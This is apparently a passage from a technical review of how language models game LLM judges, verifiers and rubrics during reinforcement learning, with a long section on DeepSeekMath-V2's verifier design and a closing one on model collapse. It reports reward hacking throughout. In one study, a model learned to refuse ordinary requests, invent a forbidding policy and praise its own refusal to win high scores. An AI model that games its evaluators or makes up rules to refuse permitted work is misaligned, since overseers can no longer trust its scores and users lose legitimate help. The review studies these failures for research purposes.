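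### Wrong answers that look right

A judge that isn't given the correct answer has to work out whether a solution is right. Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with judges of this kind. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. The table shows the models' accuracy on 200 held-out problems and the share of their answers that the judge accepted.

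| Judge | Model in training | Accuracy before | Accuracy at step 150 | Accepted before | Accepted at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |

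Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy rose by no more than 3.7 points in any of the 12 pairings, and with 200 problems a change of that size could easily be chance. Accuracy stayed flat with the strongest judge, but by the end of training with the weakest, the judge accepted nearly all of the model's answers even though almost none were right.

To test whether the training method could work, Wang repeated it with rewards based on the true answers. The larger model then gained 5.4 points on 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller model gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, so its accuracy may have stayed flat under Qwen2.5-7B for reasons other than the judge. But it finished at 32% with true answers, so the weak judges caused its fall to 2% and 9%.

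These models wrote fluent solutions with a mistake in them, unlike the empty tricks Lyu and colleagues planted. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the solution. In a sample of 220 accepted answers marked as wrong, the first error was a faulty plan in 127 cases and an arithmetic slip in 54. The accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than the rejected ones, so a length limit wouldn't have caught them.

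Accuracy on the training samples overstated progress. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the larger model's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its most likely answers rose by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. This sharpening also happened early in the runs with true answers. A developer who watched only the samples would have seen accuracy and reward rise together and had no reason to suspect the judge.

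Training can also exploit a model's errors in judging its own answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers, then trained it with direct preference optimisation to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Zhou kept accuracy this low on purpose, by making the model answer without its usual reasoning. A judge can overrate a model only by accepting wrong answers, so

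acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

At 21% accuracy the gap can be at most 79 points, and in the experiment it reached 73.5. When the model could reason, it got 84% of problems right, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was 8.6. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on problems the model usually fails, which is also where Lyu and colleagues saw gaming.

Using different judges gave little protection against wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B was not used in the training, but the share of the model's wrong answers that it accepted still rose from 48% to 57%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose from 76% to 92%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones. In one case, however, Wang found that a Llama judge rarely accepted the wrong answers that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had accepted.

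Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the proposed one cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. But it has to be able to solve the problem. It would also reject right answers to problems beyond its ability, so the developer would lose the benefit of checking being easier than solving.

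### The judge's quality or its lead over the model

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge easy to game. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a judge is easier to game when it is weaker than the model it grades. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model's accuracy started slightly below that, rose to 72.6%, and then fell while its reward kept rising. With an even weaker judge, the model began gaming it sooner.

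But a weaker judge is both worse at judging and has a smaller lead over the model, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Wang tried to separate them by pairing different judges and models. The table shows how long it took for each judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers to halve.

| Model in training | Judge | Judge's size relative to the model | Steps until rejections halved |
|---|---|---|---|
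| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 times | 26 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 times | 90 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.1 times | 19 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.0 times | 37 |

The 3-billion-parameter judge in the first row lasted less than a third as long as the 7-billion-parameter judge in the second, even though its lead was at least as large. The other two rows show the same pattern. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also lost less of their ability to reject wrong answers. Size was a poor guide to this loss, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their initial rejections.

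These results favour the judge's quality as the explanation, but with only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't statistically distinguish the effect of quality from that of the judge's lead over the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved about as many problems as the model did, so Wang didn't test the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the model clearly overtakes its judge.

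An earlier experiment gives further reason to doubt that the judge's lead is decisive. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B to judge its own solutions to Countdown puzzles under four different prompts. The model learned to game the judge under three of them, but under the fourth and most explicit prompt it improved about as much as it did with a formal checker. The judge and the starting model were the same in all four runs, so the judge's lead can't explain the difference.

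Simonds and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge a model that was better than GPT-4o at integration problems. The model scored 50% before training and 67% afterwards, while GPT-4o scored 42%. Both tasks are unusually easy to check, because a judge can recompute a sum or differentiate a proposed integral. A judge weaker than the model it grades would probably do worse on tasks where checking takes as much skill as solving.

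A judge's quality also has to be measured on the kinds of responses the model will write during training, which change as training goes on. The verifier with 97.9% accuracy graded ordinary answers well but was bad at rejecting empty ones.

Kenton and colleagues' remedy is debate. The model also plays a critic, which reads each solution and argues that it is wrong, and the judge reads both sides. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when it trained on true answers. The critic mainly helped by keeping accuracy from falling after the peak. But the critic could also game the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

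### Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges gave a one-word verdict, and a judge that reasons first might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this on general user requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores, from 0 to 9, as the truth and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict them. Some of these judges scored immediately, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

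Reasoning and non-reasoning judges both did well on ordinary responses. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. But when non-reasoning judges of any size were used for training, the trained models' scores from the judge kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising.

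The models had not become more helpful, however. A Llama-3.1-8B model had learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal. When a user asked for 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, the model replied that the platform didn't allow it to write essays. It did much the same in more than 100 responses that the researchers inspected. Even after they rewrote its instructions to target the trick, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect it.

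The trick also worked on another judge. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, this model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The reasoning judges probably imitated gpt-oss-120b so well that they shared its weaknesses, so a model that learned to fool them could also fool gpt-oss-120b. Consistent with this, when the researchers trained reasoning judges without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, models gamed those judges in the same way they had gamed the non-reasoning judges, and gpt-oss-120b still gave the models low scores.

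The amount of reasoning also mattered. Models gamed a judge that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens more severely than one that used 200. A judge that used about 980 tokens led to higher average scores from gpt-oss-120b than either of these.

### Gaming a rubric

Developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is usually

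reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Some rubrics also subtract points for faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when points are added up this way, a response can make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right dose and 1 point each for five simpler things, such as a friendly tone and clear headings. A response with the wrong dose can still earn 5 of the 10 points, as many as one that gets only the dose right. If tone and headings are easier to learn than medicine, training will favour them.

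A better judge doesn't solve this problem if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then compared it with the original. A panel of frontier models using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when frontier models compared the responses without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Language models made both comparisons, so the result shows that the two ways of judging conflict, but not which one people would agree with.

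*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for gaming during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family scores the same responses as the training judge, and a growing gap between their scores is a warning sign. This check would miss tricks that fool both judges, as some did in the experiments by Zhou and by Liu and colleagues.

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

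reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
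| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. If a feature appears in 20% of good responses and 30% of poor ones, its odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. Features with a higher ratio tended to lead to gaming sooner, probably because training reinforces whatever good responses contain. A feature that often appears in them therefore becomes more common even without the bonus, which Lyu and colleagues describe as a rise in its exposure. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations.

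The fixed format spread more slowly than the other features once gaming had begun. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for each of the others. A trick that the model cannot perform reliably is therefore less dangerous, at least until the model improves.

Gaming also made the model worse at following instructions. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, the original model scored 31.7. It scored 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above the original's 10.3, so a developer who relied on that benchmark wouldn't have noticed the loss.

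### Judges that favour their own model's text

If the generator and the judge are the same model, the judge may also prefer text simply because it resembles its own. Recent studies consistently find this preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including judges whose answers were among the weakest, and differences in quality didn't explain the effect.

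*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that rubrics don't remove judges' preference for their own responses. One proposed explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. When the study compared only responses that were highly predictable to the judge, the judge still clearly preferred its own on programming problems, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 would mean no preference. On health questions, the ratio was only 1.03. Predictability may therefore explain most of the preference on health questions but not on programming problems.

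A judge from the same family as the model it judges isn't fully independent either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every model it tested on tasks with images and text favoured its own outputs. Qwen-based judges were also biased towards other Qwen-based models in 9 of 12 pairings.

The effect of self-preference depends on how the developer uses the scores. In GRPO, all the responses in a group come from the same model. If the judge adds 0.1 to every score, the group's mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Self-preference can affect GRPO training only if it raises some responses' scores more than others, for example because those responses are more typical of the model's style.

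A filter with a fixed threshold is more vulnerable, because adding the same 0.1 to a bad trace's score can lift it above the threshold. The problem is worse when a judge chooses among traces from several models, because it can fill the training set with its own model's traces even when another model's are better.

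## DeepSeekMath-V2: training the proof writer and the proof checker together

As a model improves, its remaining mistakes become harder for a fixed scorer to spot. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, cites a scorer whose rate of rejecting wrong solutions fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Its developers tried to keep the scorer able to spot the model's mistakes by retraining it in every round.

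*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier, which scores proofs, and a generator, which writes them. Each round trains the verifier first. The generator then starts from the verifier's weights and learns by GRPO, with the verifier's scores as its main reward. Some of the generator's proofs become training data for the next verifier, which starts from a model fine-tuned on successful examples of both tasks.

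### Scoring a proof

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without the reference solution that SPLICE's tutor has. It describes any faults it finds and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

A proof that cites a published result without proving it can't score 1.

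For the first round, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematical experts scored a random sample. The verifier's reward was

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

where format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

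This reward has a loophole, because it doesn't depend on whether the faults the verifier describes are real. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the experts score it 0. A verifier could miss the division, object to a correct step elsewhere, and also give the proof 0. It would earn the full reward, though its score was right only by luck.

Recent models often reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 university-level proofs written by models, then tested 11 models as verifiers. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

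### Checking the checker

Shao and colleagues' remedy was a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated a sample of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are invalid and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if its score doesn't fit the faults it found, and otherwise it gets 1. The verifier's reward became

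reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × meta-verifier's rating

The verifier in the example now earns nothing, since the only fault it reported doesn't exist.

With this reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the gain could be evaluator gaming.

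The meta-verifier checks only for invented faults. Under its instructions, an analysis that reports no faults is reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the experts' score penalises a verifier for missing a fault, and that penalty can be mild. If the experts scored a proof 0.5 and the verifier can't find the fault, accepting the proof earns a reward of 0.5, while giving the right score with an invented fault earns nothing. The meta-verifier therefore favours leniency on such proofs, although the unchanged accuracy suggests the effect was small.

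Kong and colleagues tested a stricter version. They rewarded one verifier for its verdicts alone and another for how well its whole analysis matched the experts'. The second rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, against 67.3% for the first, and was about equally good at accepting valid ones. This supports rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict, but the test had only 94 proofs. Their meta-verifier also saw the experts' analysis, so it could penalise missed faults. DeepSeek's meta-verifier could not.

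### Rewarding the generator for admitting mistakes

Before this training, the generator was a poor judge of its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward:

reward = format × (0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m)

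Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is the score for the generator's self-assessment, judged by the same standards as in meta-verification.

Suppose the task is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and the generator checks only the first five cases. The verifier scores the proof 0. The generator earns 0.24 if it writes that the general case is missing and scores its own proof 0, but nothing if it writes that the proof is complete and scores it 1. The table shows this case and others, all with m = 1.

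| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The weights give the generator no incentive to write a bad proof and then correctly assess it as bad, because a proof that the verifier scores 1 gets a reward of at least 0.76 whatever the self-assessment. The smaller weight, on the self-assessment, can still have a large effect on hard problems. If all 16 attempts at a problem score 0, the proof term is the same for all of them, so only the self-assessment term can differ. If half of the attempts include a self-assessment that correctly reports the failure and half include one that claims success, the rewards are 0.24 and 0. GRPO's standard formula turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as when half of the attempts are right under an ordinary reward of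 1 or 0.

The last two rows show a weakness in the self-assessment term, which rewards agreement with the verifier. That is the same as rewarding honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a real fault and scores the proof 1, a generator that points out the fault and gives itself 0.5 gets a reward of 0.88, while one that doesn't mention it gets 1.00.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

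The verifier needs labels for new proofs as the generator improves, because old proofs don't contain the newer, subtler mistakes. These mistakes are also hard for people to find, so Shao and colleagues first showed the human annotators several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They then fully automated the labeling.

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m assessments of whether the fault is real. The analysis stands if a majority confirm it.
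3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis finds a fault that stands, the label is 1. In all remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Five analyses find no fault, one gives 0.5 and two give 0. If the votes confirm both analyses that gave 0, the label is 0. If they confirm only one, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

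The procedure repeats the analysis to find faults that a single reading would miss. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a given fault, at least one of 32 analyses will find it 97% of the time. The votes then remove false alarms. The developers had found that models confirm a reported fault more easily than they find one.

Repeating the analysis doesn't help with a fault that the verifier never detects. No analysis reports the fault, so the proof gets a label of 1, and training on that label teaches the next verifier to accept similar proofs. If the next verifier did detect the fault and scored the proof 0, it would earn no reward.

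Automatic labelling replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

### Competition results

Experts graded some of the results, and DeepSeek's own verifier graded the others.

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
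| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition | Experts | 118 of 120 points, where the best human score was 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the easier half, competitive on the harder half |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
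| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Own verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of self-correction |

The first two results reach the gold-medal standard. All three competition results came from a large search, in which the final model wrote 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained for several rounds to score well with this line of verifiers and the other two models had not. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) later used a different judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to grade several models on IMO-ProofBench. DeepSeekMath-V2 averaged 57.9% and Gemini 3 Pro itself averaged 58.7%.

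### Can the two models share blind spots?

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that self-training needs an outside standard and that a second model can't supply it. They write that pairs of generators and checkers "tend to regress into reward hacking via tacit cooperation". In their system, a program enters the training set only if running it frees up storage space. They don't test their claim about pairs on DeepSeekMath-V2, but other experiments show how such a failure could happen.

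Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained one model to write responses and to check them against a list of requirements, updating it in both roles at once. Over 400 steps, its measured reward rose while its accuracy at following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse" because the checker comes to approve almost everything. When the two roles share weights, a model can raise its reward by writing better or by checking less strictly. Adding labelled checking examples and a penalty for wrongly approving responses reduced the problem.

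DeepSeek's design prevents this shortcut within a round. The generator can't make the verifier that grades it more lenient, and the verifier is rewarded for matching labels, so it would lose reward on flawed proofs if it approved everything.

A verifier with the same origins as the generator may still miss the mistakes the generator tends to make. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports evidence of this from questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers without being told which model had written each one. They were more likely to accept their own, even after the analysis accounted for lenient judges and for errors that are easy to accept.

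Joint training also has an advantage, because it trains the verifier on the mistakes the generator currently makes. In *V_1* (2026), a model that learned to check its own latest programs did better on every coding benchmark than one that learned from programs collected before training. Kong and colleagues also found that models that were better at writing proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models.

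DeepSeek's main answer to the objection is that experts scored the first proofs, checked a sample of the automatic labels and graded the competition entries. The competition grades are the best evidence. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 analyses, and the experts agreed that these proofs were right. On the other problems, the generator usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. If the two roles had started approving nonsense, the experts would have noticed. But the three competitions had only 24 problems, and the experts saw the highest-scoring proofs for them. They could easily have missed a blind spot that affected a few percent of the training labels.

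### What later systems adopted

DeepSeek soon used the method in a general model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a variant called Speciale, whose training included the method, also reached the gold-medal standard at IMO 2025.

Developers outside DeepSeek mostly used its trained models without repeating the joint training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes fine-tuning on 816,000 examples of writing and checking proofs, all generated by Speciale. Qu and colleagues explain that the method is difficult to copy because DeepSeek hadn't released the training data or the reward functions, and because the pipeline needs human judgements at several stages.

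QED-Nano, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 20.4% on IMO-ProofBench before training and 39.5% after fine-tuning on about 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning with a fixed judge and a marking scheme for each problem then barely changed that score (40.0%), but raised the score on another proof benchmark from 33.3% to 44.9%. An experienced human evaluator found no clear evidence that the model was exploiting weaknesses in Gemini 3 Pro, the judge used for testing.

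In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 as a fixed judge to train SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model. They first replaced any response that had leaked formatting markers or severe repetition with a standard fallback answer, so that SU-01 couldn't earn reward for flawed output that the judge might misgrade. During this stage, SU-01's score rose from 25.2% to 38.1% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench but hardly changed on the easier half. The stage also included practice at repairing failed proofs and repeated training on rare successes, so the gain may not be entirely due to the judge. With a long search at test time, SU-01 scored 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025, as graded by experts.

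The system closest to DeepSeek's design competed officially at IMO 2026, where the graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for gold. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. For reinforcement learning they largely kept DeepSeek's reward, but gave the proof score a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. They don't report how much difference the new weights made.

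Moshkov and colleagues also measured how often their verifiers were wrong. They used 300 difficult proofs and treated the grades from three outside models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, as correct. Each version of Nemotron judged every proof eight times.

| Verifier | Perfect scores required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
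| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

Combining the two trained versions helped because they missed partly different faults, even though they came from the same original model. The fine-tuned version alone accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other version rejected six of those. But the strict panel also rejected four-fifths of the correct proofs. In a search this mostly causes delay, since a rejected proof can still be revised or submitted at the end, but a filter for training data would lose those proofs.

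The strict panel accepted only two of the wrong proofs. One had a minor gap. The other relied on an invalid claim about swapping columns, yet it received a perfect score in all 24 judgements by the three versions of Nemotron. More votes from these models would probably not have caught the error, but the outside models gave the proof 0. Li and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake, an invalid rearrangement of columns, in SU-01's failed solution to problem 6 of IMO 2025. Both projects had fine-tuned models on text generated by DeepSeek models, which could explain the resemblance, but it may also be an easy mistake to make.

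Outside models don't always help either. Nemotron's verifier and the three outside models all estimated the system's IMO 2026 score at about 32, two points too high, because they gave too much credit for problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" of model-based grading, though it was fairly mild, since Nemotron's strict panel had not accepted either solution as a complete proof.

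## Drift when models are trained on their predecessors' outputs

DeepSeek retrained its verifier because the generator's mistakes kept changing. But self-training can make a model worse even when every grade is correct, because each model copies its predecessor imperfectly and the next model copies that imperfect version.

Researchers use "drift" for three changes that can occur across successive models. Samples can become more alike. Errors can accumulate as one model's mistakes become the next one's training examples. A behavioural trait, such as flattery, can also grow stronger. These changes can happen separately, and a test that detects one may miss the others.

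### Model collapse

The best-known result on lost variety and accumulated errors comes from work on ordinary text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its outputs have little variety and barely resemble the original data.

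Random sampling alone can cause this drift. Suppose 2% of a model's traces use an unusual but sound method, and the next model trains on 100 randomly sampled traces and reproduces their proportions exactly. There is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 uses the method, in which case it is permanently lost. If it survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. In this idealised case, only one method eventually remains, and each method's chance of being that one equals its original share. The unusual method therefore has a 98% chance of eventually disappearing. In real models, errors can also arise because the model can't represent the data exactly or because training doesn't find the best fit.

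Shumailov and colleagues tested this drift with OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. Each generation trained on continuations written by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 34 for the model trained on real text and 20 to 28 points higher for later generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

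Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the loss of variety, because beam search looks for the most likely continuation and so leaves out rare ones even before the next model trains on the text.

### Adding new data to the old

In these experiments, new data mostly replaced the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each new batch to all the earlier data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on a set of children's stories, then had each model write a new set of the same size. Replacing the data made every later generation worse at predicting the original stories, while adding to it maintained or improved performance.

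The larger dataset explains only part of this. When the researchers used only the latest model's stories but generated enough to match the growing dataset's size, performance still fell, though more slowly.

They also analysed a sequence of linear models, each fitted to noisy outputs of the one before it. If c is the squared error that one batch of noise causes, the errors add up as follows.

| Data used for fit i | Error added by fit i | Total after 100 fits |
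|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | c | 100c |
| Latest model's output, i batches of it | c/i | 5.2c |
| All batches so far, including the original | c/i² | 1.6c |

In the last row, the newest batch is only one of i batches, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error never exceeds about 1.64c, while the totals in the other two rows grow without limit.

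Keeping the original stories in the training set was enough to prevent collapse, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

Even with this remedy, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors in image models grew slowly and that details such as glasses disappeared from generated faces. Later work disputes how well the remedy works. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded, and a model can meet that standard even if more data no longer helps it.

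Neither of the 2024 studies filtered the generated text for correctness. A reasoning loop usually keeps the same problems and known answers in every round, which gives the model an external source of correction even when all the traces are new. Costello and colleagues replaced their whole dataset each round, and accuracy still rose for four rounds. Other developers combine several safeguards. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a pipeline that accumulates verified examples and restarts from the same base model every round.

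### Loss of variety in reasoning

An answer check limits the loss of variety but doesn't stop it. In Zhang's five-round experiment, the overlap in wording between solutions rose to about 0.40 with an answer check or majority voting, higher than with step checks but much lower than with no filter.

Wording is only a rough guide to variety, because two solutions can use different words for the same method. Pass@k measures variety by whether it helps solve problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%.

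Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 10%. Its average pass@1 is 30% and its average pass@16 is about 91%. If training changes the two rates to 80% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@16 falls to 50%.

Tracking Qwen3-8B's uncertainty about the next token would not have revealed that its solutions had become less varied. The model was more uncertain than a version trained with GRPO, even though the GRPO version solved problems in more varied ways. A model can apparently vary its phrasing a lot while relying on few methods.

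Losing variety also makes a wrong majority vote harder to correct. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the vote, and its method preserved more correct alternatives to the majority answer than comparable methods did.

The problems can lose variety too, if the model writes them. In R-Zero, a model writes and solves its own mathematics problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base reached an average of 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks after three rounds of R-Zero, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The paper attributes the decline to problems that repeat earlier rounds or test the same skill in new words. With the paper's own method, which penalises both kinds of repetition, the same model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6.

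### Errors that build up with a sound scorer

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on their own solutions to programming problems, rewarding only solutions that a program graded as correct. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Evaluator gaming can't explain the fall, because it would have raised the score.

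The training method was REINFORCE, which is simpler than GRPO and doesn't compare solutions within a group. Lin argues that training first strengthened useful behaviour and then narrowed the model around brittle patterns that had earned rewards. Penalties for moving too far from earlier versions of the model didn't prevent the fall.

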